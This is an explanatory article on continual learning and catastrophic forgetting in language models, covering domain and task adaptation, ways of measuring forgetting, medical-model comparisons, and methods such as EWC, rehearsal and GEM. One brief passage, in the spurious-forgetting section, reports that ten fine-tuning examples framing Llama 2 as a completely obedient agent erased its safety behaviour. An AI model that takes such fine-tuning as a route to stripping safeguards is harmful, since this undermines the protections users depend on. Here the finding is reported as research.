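# Continual learning for pretrained language models: adapting to domains and tasks without losing general ability

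## Two kinds of further training and the risk of forgetting

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a model on new material without destroying what it could already do. It matters for language models because few organisations build one from scratch. A hospital or a bank normally takes a model that another company has trained on a very large and varied body of text, then trains it further on its own documents or tasks. This usually improves the model at the intended job, but it can also make the model worse at other things, sometimes much worse.

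### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, nowadays almost always of the transformer type, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Pretraining gives those weights their first useful values. The network receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for large language models, write the loss over a text of $T$ tokens as

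$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1}).$$

Some earlier models, including BERT and RoBERTa, instead learn to fill in masked words in the middle of a text, using the same kind of loss. The text needs no human labels, so the training set can be very large, and RoBERTa's was more than 160 gigabytes. The pretrained model has a broad command of language and considerable general knowledge, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives and follows instructions poorly.

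Suppose a hospital wants a model for clinical coding, which means reading a patient's discharge note and assigning the standard diagnosis codes used for billing and statistics. A general model's training data includes some medical text but few hospital notes, which consist largely of abbreviations and fragments. It also includes no examples of the coding task in the form the hospital needs.

The hospital can start by continuing the pretraining on a few million of its own notes, with the same loss and still without labels. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) named this domain-adaptive pretraining. A domain is a topic or genre with characteristic vocabulary and style. When the new text covers more than one field, the method is usually called continued pretraining. A smaller version, task-adaptive pretraining, uses only the unlabelled text from one task's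 dataset, here the few thousand discharge notes that the hospital has set aside for coding. This is far less text, but all of it resembles the notes the model will have to code.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The training data are now pairs, a note $x_i$ and the correct codes $y_i$, and the loss covers only the answers:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),$$

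where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of request at once, so that the model learns to do what a user asks. Most public chat models have been through it, and through a further stage of training on human preferences, before any hospital downloads them. A hospital that starts from such a model therefore has more to lose than one that starts from a model fresh out of pretraining.

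### Why new training overwrites old abilities

Every one of these stages changes the weights by gradient descent. The training program works out how the loss on the current batch of examples would respond to a small change in each weight, and takes a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. The old data appear nowhere in this rule. For a small step, the loss on the old data changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{new}}$. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the old loss falls as well, and learning to code helps with other work on hospital notes. If they point in opposite directions, each step that improves the coding makes something else worse, and no signal in the training tells the optimiser to stop.

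Researchers knew early on that new learning would disturb old learning in a neural network, but the extent surprised them. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of training on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work. After five more rounds the figure was 1%, and by 15 rounds the network answered none of the ones correctly. Performance dropped at first even on 2+1 and 1+2, which belong to both lists. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in several network designs, and none of the variants he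 tried solved the problem. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually.

This sharp loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned two conflicting lists when trained on them together, so some setting of the weights must work for both, and the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. According to French, learning the first set moves the network to one point in the space of possible weights, and learning the second moves it to another point that suits only the second set. Because all the knowledge is stored in the same weights, and the loss function can change abruptly over short distances, even a small change to the weights can severely damage earlier learning. Sharing weights also allows the network to generalise, so a designer cannot simply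 remove it.

Further training must balance stability, which means keeping old abilities, against plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. A model with every weight frozen is perfectly stable but can't learn anything. An early result suggested that pretrained models might avoid the most severe forgetting. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that when a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, later items from that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference, because they resembled what the network had already learned. English is also regular to some extent, so a large language model begins further training in a better position than the addition network did, though how much better depends on how much the new material differs from the old.

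### Three conflicts in practice

The hospital faces the conflict between stability and plasticity in more than one form. When it trains a model on notes, the conflict is between learning the domain and keeping general ability. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to compare released models before and after various stages of training. Models that had continued pretraining on program code or mathematics showed low to moderate forgetting across most subjects. The mathematical models forgot more than the code models, and larger models forgot somewhat less. Some of the damage was to how the models responded more than to what they knew. For example, a model specialised for code might answer a question about a US president and then carry on into a block of code.

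Instruction-following is especially vulnerable to forgetting because plain text contains few instructions. Continued pretraining can remove this ability from an instruction-tuned model, and *IKnow* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this by turning the new domain text into dialogues of instruction and response. Other losses can be harder to notice. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Thede and colleagues in which further training also affected calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and performance across languages.

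Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it forget some of what it learned about the wider domain, because a task's dataset normally covers only a narrow part of its field. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of a dataset on chemicals and proteins that draws on recent, high-impact abstracts from hand-picked categories of the medical literature. Similarly, training on thousands of discharge notes paired with short lists of codes could erode what the model had learned from nursing notes and radiology reports, since the coding task never requires that knowledge.

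Then the hospital decides that the model should also draft referral letters. The new task competes with the old one, as in the addition experiment, and coding accuracy may drop while the letters improve. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than the research literature had led them to expect. This is probably partly because researchers often study long sequences of narrow tasks, which cause more forgetting than one round of instruction tuning on varied data.

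### Families of method

Four kinds of method recur in the cases below. Replay, or rehearsal, mixes old data, or a substitute for it, into the new training data. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss for moving the weights away from their old values. A third approach limits which weights can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction added to them. In on-policy training, the model learns from outputs it has just produced, which tends to keep it close to its existing behaviour.

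Each method has a drawback. Replay needs old data, which the maker of a public model rarely releases and which a hospital may have no right to keep. Regularisation that estimates the importance of every weight needs a lot of computing resources when a model has billions of them, as Chen and colleagues point out. Restricting which weights can change can in principle limit learning too, though it need not. In medical and mathematical tests, *ADEPT* (2025) copied the layers that mattered least for general ability, trained only 15% of the parameters, and beat full training by up to 5.76% on general benchmarks and 5.58% in the target field.

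### How researchers measure forgetting

The easiest way to measure forgetting is to compute the loss on old text. The hospital sets aside some general prose, computes the model's loss on it before and after training, and treats a rise as forgetting. Gururangan and colleagues used loss to check learning: RoBERTa's loss on biomedical papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after training on such papers. Loss responds to small changes and can be computed without questions or prompts, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can still do anything useful with what it has read.

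Direct prompting comes closer to what a user would see. The tester asks the model benchmark questions before and after further training and compares the scores. Harmon and colleagues argue that average scores can mislead because remembering one fact does not make up for losing another. They count questions that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right, and then correct for guessing.

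Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 60 after. It may have lost 15 correct answers and gained five. If the model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know an answer, three in four guesses are wrong, so its 30 wrong answers before training imply about 10 lucky guesses. Because 40% of its answers are wrong after training, the correction attributes four of the lost answers to lucky guesses turning wrong by chance. Subtracting these from the 15 lost answers leaves 11 points of forgetting, compared with a ten-point drop in average accuracy.

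The remaining measure is the score after fresh fine-tuning. The tester trains the model briefly on labelled examples of the old task, then tests it on other examples. Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, did this after training RoBERTa on six domains in turn. Training with no protection against forgetting lowered scores by only about one point on average. The idea goes back to Hetherington and Seidenberg in 1989, who measured how long a network took to relearn old material and often found relearning very quick, although later work showed that some forgetting is more severe.

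The measures disagree because they detect different kinds of damage. A model that has learned to answer in diagnosis codes may fail a general quiz, yet fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples in the quiz format might restore its score. A test after fresh fine-tuning would then show almost no forgetting. That result is useful to a hospital that plans to fine-tune the model again, but it misses failures that would affect a doctor using the model today.

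Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, separated the two cases with invented biographies. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Yet even after the second task ended, retraining the model on half of the first group raised its accuracy on the other half to about 96%. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this drop in accuracy without a loss of knowledge spurious forgetting.

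They found a similar pattern in a real chat model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Training on ten examples that presented it as a completely obedient agent lowered its safety score from 100% to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals raised the score back to about 99%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a fact can be present and out of reach. In their simplified model each fact links a key (the subject) to an answer, and all keys share a common component of strength $\alpha$. Training on new facts then moves the internal representation $h$ of every old fact at approximately

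$$\dot h_{\mathrm{old}} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta_{\mathrm{new}},$$

where $\bar\delta_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. All the old representations shift together, so the differences between them survive, but the shift favours the new answers and hides the old ones.

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part that is specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to interfere with them too, and further training removes it. Recall of the old facts then partly recovers, without any training on old data. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause a slow, lasting loss.

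Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new answers all lay in one region of the vocabulary, but it declined without recovering when they were spread out. Clinical coding looks more like the first case, since every answer comes from one list of codes, but most of the evidence comes from synthetic data. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues saw recovery only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers.

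### The forgetting rate and KL divergence

To sum up a whole sequence of domains or tasks in one number, Ke and colleagues use the forgetting rate:

$$\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\left(A_{k,k}-A_{t,k}\right).$$

Here $A_{k,k}$ is the score on domain $k$ just after the model learns it, and $A_{t,k}$ is the score on the same domain after the model has learned all $t$ domains. The rate excludes the last domain because no training follows it. Suppose a model learns three domains and scores 80 on the first and 70 on the second just after learning each. At the end it scores 77 and 71. It has lost three points on the first and gained one on the second, so the rate is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. A negative rate means later training raised the average score on the earlier domains.

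This rate can hide forgetting because a gain in one domain cancels a loss in another, and it leaves out general abilities that the model had before the sequence began. Definitions of the rate also vary. Chen and colleagues measure each drop from the highest earlier score, so if the first domain's score had risen to 82 after the second round of training, its drop would count as five points and the rate would be 2.

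KL divergence measures something else, namely how far training has moved a model's outputs. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same possible outputs it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to outputs that $p$ favours. If a model at first splits its probability evenly between two codes for a note, and after training splits it 90 to 10, the divergence from the old distribution to the new is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is about 0.37, so the order matters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the original model first and average over inputs from the new task. A developer can therefore compute the figure during training without any of the old data, and they report that it predicts how much a model will forget.

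## RoBERTa trained further on a domain and on a task

By 2020, models such as RoBERTa had been trained on text from so many sources that it was unclear whether a specialist field still needed its own model. Several groups had reported gains from further training on specialist text, such as biomedical papers, but each had studied one domain and started from a model trained on a smaller, less varied corpus. Gururangan and colleagues tested further training of RoBERTa in four domains. They measured the effects of domain-adaptive and task-adaptive pretraining separately and together.

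### Four domains and eight tasks

The domains were biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews. For each domain, the team continued the masked-word training of a fresh copy of RoBERTa for 12,500 steps, about one pass through the domain's text. The texts ranged from 2 billion tokens for reviews to 8 billion for computer science. For task-adaptive pretraining, the team made 100 passes over the unlabelled text of one task's training set, masking different words at random on each pass. They also trained a version on the domain first and then on the task.

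Each version, along with an unadapted RoBERTa for comparison, then went through supervised fine-tuning on the task's labelled examples. Each domain had two classification tasks. In ChemProt, for example, the model classifies the relation between a chemical and a protein, and in ACL-ARC it classifies the reason one paper cites another. The scores below are F1, averaged over five runs. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.

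| Task | Domain | Labelled examples | RoBERTa | Domain text | Task text | Both | Unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | Biomedicine | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RCT | Biomedicine | about 180,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| ACL-ARC | Computer science | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| SciERC | Computer science | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
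| HyperPartisan | News | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| AGNews | News | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness | Reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| IMDB | Reviews | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Domain training raised the ACL-ARC score from 63.0 to 75.4. Task training alone raised it to 67.4, and both together raised it to 75.6. Domain training did not improve the score on AGNews, a news classification task. Training on both domain and task text gave the best result on every task except HyperPartisan, where task text alone did better, but by much less than the variation between runs.

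The ACL-ARC jump is the study's most striking result and one of its least certain. The test set has only 139 examples, and the unadapted model's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across the five runs. On the development set, the same domain training raised the score by only 1.9 points, from 71.3 to 73.2. The average gain over the other seven tasks is about 1.4 points for domain training and 1.6 for task training. Task training beat domain training on five of the eight tasks, using a tiny fraction of the text.

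### Distance from the original corpus

Gururangan and colleagues expected the gain to depend on how much a domain differed from RoBERTa's original training data. They compared the 10,000 most frequent words in each domain, excluding very common words such as "the", with those in text similar to the original data. News and reviews had a strong overlap with this text. The two kinds of scientific paper had much less, and scientific tasks had the largest gains.

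The likely reason is that training can only teach a model what it does not yet predict well. RoBERTa's original corpus included a large news collection, and its loss on news was already 1.08, lower than its loss of 1.19 on text resembling the whole corpus. After 12,500 more training steps on news, its loss on news rose slightly to 1.16. Further training on computer science papers lowered its loss on those papers from 1.63 to 1.34.

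However, there were only four domains, and the amount of labelled data varied as well as the distance. Both computer science tasks have only a few thousand labelled examples, while three of the four news and review tasks have 20,000 or more. A model with that many labels can learn much of what it needs during fine-tuning. The effect also appears within the biomedical domain, where scores rose by 2.3 points on ChemProt, which has about 4,000 labels, and by 0.4 on RCT, which has about 180,000.

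Better evidence on distance comes from generative models, which predict the next word. Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, trained three sizes of GPT-2, OLMo-1B and LLaMA-7B separately on sections of Wikipedia and on scientific fields. They turned text samples into vectors and measured distance as $\lVert \mu_C - \mu_D \rVert^2$, where $\mu_C$ is the average vector for the original corpus and $\mu_D$ the average for the new domain. They measured progress by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Training on the scientific fields, which were further from the original corpus, always improved perplexity on unseen text from the same field, but training on the Wikipedia sections tended to worsen it, even on text from the same section.

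Most of that damage occurred on a handful of tokens unrelated to the subject, such as line breaks. A rise in perplexity can therefore exaggerate how much a model has lost. Öncel and colleagues did not test whether the models became worse at any task. They advise developers to look at the original corpus before deciding whether to adapt a model, but developers can do this only if the model's maker has published that corpus or a similar one.

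### Training on the wrong text

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether more training on text about any subject would help. They evaluated each task with a model adapted to a domain that shared little vocabulary with the task's own, using the reviews model for the biomedical tasks, for example, and the computer science model for the news tasks. Five of the eight scores fell below those of plain RoBERTa. The score on HyperPartisan, a task of judging whether an article is extremely partisan, fell by about ten points, though its test set has just 65 articles. Scores on the two computer science tasks improved a little even with the news model.

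Domain labels are also a rough guide to which text will help. News and reviews share about 40% of their frequent words, partly because newspapers publish reviews of films and phones too. A model adapted to news did about as well as plain RoBERTa on both review tasks.

Training RoBERTa further on another task's text, even text from the same domain, can cancel the benefit of the extra training or leave the model worse than plain RoBERTa. ChemProt and RCT both consist of biomedical abstracts, but a RoBERTa trained on RCT's unlabelled text and then fine-tuned for ChemProt scored 80.4, compared with 82.6 after training on ChemProt's own text and 81.9 with no extra pretraining. ACL-ARC fell from 67.4 to 64.1 when the model had trained on SciERC's text instead, though this was still slightly above the score without extra pretraining. Using another task's text also removed RCT's small gain, leaving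 it at 87.1 against 87.2 for plain RoBERTa, and lowered HyperPartisan to about 82, well below plain RoBERTa's 86.6.

Training on one subject does not always produce the best model for that subject. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) fine-tuned models on medical questions from single specialties and tested them on several. A model fine-tuned on neurology had the best cardiology score, 69.9%, and the matching model did not come first in any specialty. These models trained on labelled questions, which presumably look much alike across specialties. ChemProt and RCT require quite different judgements about a text, so less of what a model learns from one helps with the other.

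### Order and cost

In the combined version, the domain stage always came first. Gururangan and colleagues speculated that the reverse order could cause catastrophic forgetting of the task's text. This is plausible because, for a small dataset, the task stage takes a few hundred steps and the domain stage takes 12,500, enough to overwrite what the model learned in the shorter stage. However, they did not test the reverse order, so they did not measure this forgetting. Because the task text belongs to the domain, some of what the model learned from it might survive a long domain stage. They also did not try mixing the two kinds of text in a single stage.

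Task training takes very little compute. One experiment kept only 500 labelled examples from RCT, about 80 kilobytes of text, and treated the rest of the training set as unlabelled. Task training on the 500 examples was nearly 60 times faster than domain training on 47 gigabytes of papers, but it raised the score only from 79.3 to 79.8, while domain training raised it to 82.5. Adding the unlabelled examples, about 27 megabytes, brought task training to 83.4, slightly better than domain training on a corpus more than a thousand times larger but less closely matched to the task. Many organisations have unlabelled text of this kind. For example, a hospital that has coded a few hundred discharge notes by hand will usually have many thousands more without codes.

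Where no such pool exists, a program can assemble one from the domain text. The team used a small, fast language model to represent sentences as vectors, then picked the domain sentences closest to each task sentence. With 500 neighbours per sentence, the score on ACL-ARC was 75.5, about the same as after training on the full domain. On ChemProt it was 83.3, compared with 84.2 after full domain training.

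### General ability

Gururangan and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain, starting each time from the original RoBERTa. No model had to learn a second domain while keeping the first, a problem that later studies took up. The researchers also tested each model only on the kind of task it was meant for, so the scores don't show whether a biomedical RoBERTa could still do everything else the original could.

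An appendix does contain one sign of damage. On text resembling RoBERTa's original corpus, the loss rose from 1.19 to 1.33 after training on news, 1.63 after biomedicine, 1.82 after computer science and 2.07 after reviews. After training on reviews, the geometric average of the probability the model gave to the correct hidden word fell from about 30% to about 13%. Reviews are much shorter than the other documents, which may explain part of that drop. The higher loss also doesn't show whether fresh fine-tuning would restore performance on general tasks.

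This omission mattered less in 2020, because users fine-tuned a model like RoBERTa for one job and didn't need it for anything else. People now give a single model all kinds of instructions. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) argues that a score in the target field is no longer enough to judge domain training. Its example is a legal assistant, which may need general reasoning before it gets to any question of law.

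### Medical models against their own base models

Domain training could help large generative models less than it helps RoBERTa, because they were trained on far more text, so fewer domains are distant from their training data, and because users often prompt them directly without fine-tuning them for the task. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, each against the general model it was built from, on 22 sets of questions. Eight sets drew on real clinical notes, and the rest tested medical knowledge, mostly with exam questions.

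Small changes in a prompt can change a model's score a lot, so they searched for the best prompt for each model, trying up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recomputed the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a medical model as better only if the middle 95% of these differences lay entirely above zero, and as worse if they lay entirely below.

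| Test | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, prompted with three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, prompted with three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

With prompting, the medical models lost more often than they won. They lost some comparisons because they failed to answer in the expected format. When Jeong and colleagues asked the knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical models lost 34.8% of comparisons, but only 14.6% when every model was forced to choose one of the answer letters. Wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%, and most comparisons were still ties. Medical training had evidently made some models worse at following the format but left their medical knowledge about the same.

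The results after fine-tuning are closer to those for RoBERTa. On the knowledge questions, medical models won just over half of the comparisons and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. Models built on the older Llama 2 tended to win more often than those built on Llama 3, as one would expect if medical training adds less to a stronger general model. On clinical notes, almost every comparison was a tie.

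How much the new text differs from the original training corpus helps to explain both results. Most of these medical models trained mainly on articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Common general corpora often contain PubMed text already, so further training on it may have added little, as with news for RoBERTa. Hospital notes would have differed more from the original corpus, and journal articles are a poor substitute for them. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes is therefore in a different position, which Jeong and colleagues did not test.

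They also show how earlier evaluations could have found gains so easily. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference in raw accuracy as a win, the medical models' win rate on knowledge questions without worked examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. For one model and one set of questions, the two best prompt formats differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

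The comparison tests released products more than domain pretraining alone, because several of the medical models had also trained on exam questions or conversations, and the makers of two did not disclose their data. Most of the fine-tuning results come from LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have given different ones. All the questions had fixed answers, so the comparison leaves out advice to patients and other open-ended writing.

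### Later evidence for and against

Later comparisons, however, found little evidence that medical models outperform general ones. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested whether models could critically assess biomedical articles, and found a significant difference between a medical model and its general counterpart in only one case. *BRIDGE* (2025) compared 95 models on clinical text and found no overall advantage for medical ones. The best medical model, MedGemma-27B, came 14th, ahead of several larger general models.

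Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Medmarks*, which tested newer medical models. On 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, MedGemma-27B had an average win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for its general counterpart, Gemma 3 27B. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 0.378, against 0.321 for its counterpart. A larger model, Baichuan-M3, scored slightly below its base on these benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly above it on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516), which Jeong and colleagues had left out. These results are good evidence that medical specialisation can still help, but weaker evidence about domain pretraining, because Warner and colleagues compared finished models without separating the effects of their training stages. They also chose prompts for each benchmark and not for each model.

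To isolate the effect of domain text, a developer has to train both a specialist and a general control. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) did this in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They filtered three sets of 8.4 billion tokens each, on law, medicine and accounting, from 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They trained each specialist for seven passes over its own set and the control for one pass over all the text, so that both used the same amount of computing. Because the control also trained on Portuguese, better command of the language could not by itself explain an advantage for the specialists.

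The specialist models did better in their own field at every size, in all three domains. The measure was the inverse of the probability a model gave to the correct letter in Brazilian professional exams. This is more sensitive than counting right answers but further from what a user would notice. The 14-billion-parameter legal model reached its best result with 4.3 times less computing than its control, compared with 1.6 times less for the smallest model. The team had expected large models to benefit less from specialising, because they have room for both general and specialist knowledge. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff et al., 2026) also reports gains over the source models, for eight Qwen models trained on German medical text.

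A very small model may learn a field's style without learning its facts. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that was trained further on medical text. Its perplexity on such text roughly halved during this training, while its average score on medical and general benchmarks went from 29.9% to 30.0%. Both scores were close to random guessing, so the benchmarks could have missed modest learning.

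A model that improves with further training can also remain worse than an existing general model if it started out weak. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained a Taiwanese version of Llama 3 8B on about 107 billion further tokens, mostly Taiwanese and German legal text, and then instruction-tuned it. Its score on Taiwanese bar exam questions rose from 24.9% to 28.6%. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 38.8% without this legal training.

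Specialising had a drawback in the Portuguese experiment too, where the legal specialists did worse on new general exams in Portuguese than the models trained on unfiltered text. Malaquias Junior and colleagues used general questions in English to measure forgetting. On these, the specialists did better than the models trained on unfiltered text as model size increased, apparently because they needed fewer training steps to reach their best legal score. The team measured forgetting at that best point, after about 12.6 billion tokens for the largest specialist, so the results do not show how much it would have forgotten over the full seven passes.

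## Older continual learning methods tried on BERT and RoBERTa

Gururangan and colleagues did not try to stop RoBERTa from forgetting while it learned a new domain. Methods already existed, but researchers had mostly tested them on much smaller networks. Rongali, Jagannatha and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Domain-Tuning for Pretrained Language Models*, tried four of them on RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. They continued each model's masked-word training for one pass over a medical corpus that combined research abstracts with notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Three of the methods need a sample of old text, for which the team used WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, because Wikipedia formed a large part of all three models' original training data.

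### How the four methods work

Rehearsal adds the loss on old text to the loss on new text:

$$L = \ell_{\mathrm{new}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{old}}.$$

At each training step, Rongali and colleagues computed the loss on one batch of medical text and one batch of WikiText, then added $\lambda$ times the WikiText loss to the medical loss. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the old text counted a tenth as much as the new.

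An L2 penalty needs no old text. It adds a cost for moving any weight away from its starting value $\theta_i^*$:

$$L = \ell_{\mathrm{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

The drawback is that it treats all weights alike, although a model depends on some far more than on others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies each weight's penalty by an estimate of its importance, $F_i$:

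$$L = \ell_{\mathrm{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{old}}^{(j)}}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

To find $F_i$, the program runs the original model on $N$ samples of old text before the new training begins. For each sample, it computes the slope of the loss with respect to the weight and squares it, then averages the squares over all the samples. Statisticians call this average the weight's Fisher information. Without the squaring, positive and negative slopes from different samples would largely cancel out, even for a weight the model relies on.

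Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and training moves two weights by 0.2 each. If one weight has an importance of 10, its penalty is ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. If the other has an importance of 0.1, its penalty is 0.002. The optimiser can change the unimportant weight almost freely, but changing the important one is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss on medical text by more than the penalty. An L2 penalty would be 0.02 for each weight. EWC estimates each weight's importance separately, so it misses cases in which two weights matter only in combination.

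Gradient episodic memory (GEM), published by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato in 2017, restricts the direction of each training step and lets the weights move any distance. The program computes one gradient on new text, $g_{\mathrm{new}}$, and one on old text, $g_{\mathrm{old}}$. If their dot product is zero or positive, the two do not conflict, and the program takes the step as it is. If the dot product is negative, the program first removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old one:

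$$\tilde g = g_{\mathrm{new}} - \frac{g_{\mathrm{new}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{old}}}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\mathrm{old}}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, a new gradient of (3, 1) and an old gradient of (−1, 1). The gradients' dot product is −2 and the squared length of the old gradient is 2, so the corrected gradient is (2, 2). Its dot product with the old gradient is zero, so a small step no longer affects the old loss. When there are several earlier tasks, GEM stores examples from each and finds the gradient closest to the new one that doesn't conflict with any of the earlier tasks' gradients. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) still uses both EWC and this general form of GEM as baselines for language models.

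Rehearsal and GEM needed about twice as much computation as plain training because each step processed a second batch of the same size. L2 and EWC added very little computation.

### RoBERTa after medical training

The team then fine-tuned every model separately on four tasks, two general and two medical. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and emrQA contains questions about patient records. In SNLI and MedNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI uses everyday sentences and MedNLI uses clinical ones. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores on the question-answering tasks and its accuracy on the other two, averaged over three runs.

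| Medical training | SQuAD 2.0 | SNLI | emrQA | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 91.4 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Plain | 76.3 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Rehearsal | 79.3 | 90.8 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| L2 | 81.8 | 91.4 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| EWC | 81.4 | 91.3 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| GEM | 76.6 | 89.9 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

Plain medical training lowered the SQuAD score from 81.8 to 76.3, even after fine-tuning on SQuAD's labelled examples. With EWC the score was 81.4, and MedNLI accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than after plain training. Rehearsal gave the best MedNLI accuracy, 85.4%, and prevented about half of the loss on SQuAD. GEM made little difference. Its correction depends on the gradient from one small batch of old text, which is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the old data.

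The same medical training harmed BERT far less, lowering its SQuAD score by 0.9 points. The team lacked the resources to tune the settings for each model and method, so better settings could change the ranking of the methods.

They also took models fine-tuned on MedNLI and tested them on SNLI without further training. RoBERTa's accuracy was 45% after plain medical training, 51% with EWC and 52% with rehearsal. Guessing would give about 33%. These scores are all low, but they suggest that protecting general knowledge makes a medical model more robust on text from outside its field.

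Arumae and Bhatia (2020) also found, in *CALM*, that EWC helped RoBERTa keep its general ability. They trained it on more than four billion tokens of biomedical papers and tried several values of $\lambda$. Its average score on the five general language tasks that suffered most fell from 87.6 to 83.0 without EWC and to 86.3 with it. At finding the names of chemicals and diseases, the original model scored 84.9, the model trained without EWC scored 86.7, and the one trained with EWC scored 86.1.

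Replay helped general ability much less in their tests, with an average of 83.8. Their best version replayed 0.1% of the old text in a single update at the end of training, whereas Rongali and colleagues included old text at every step.

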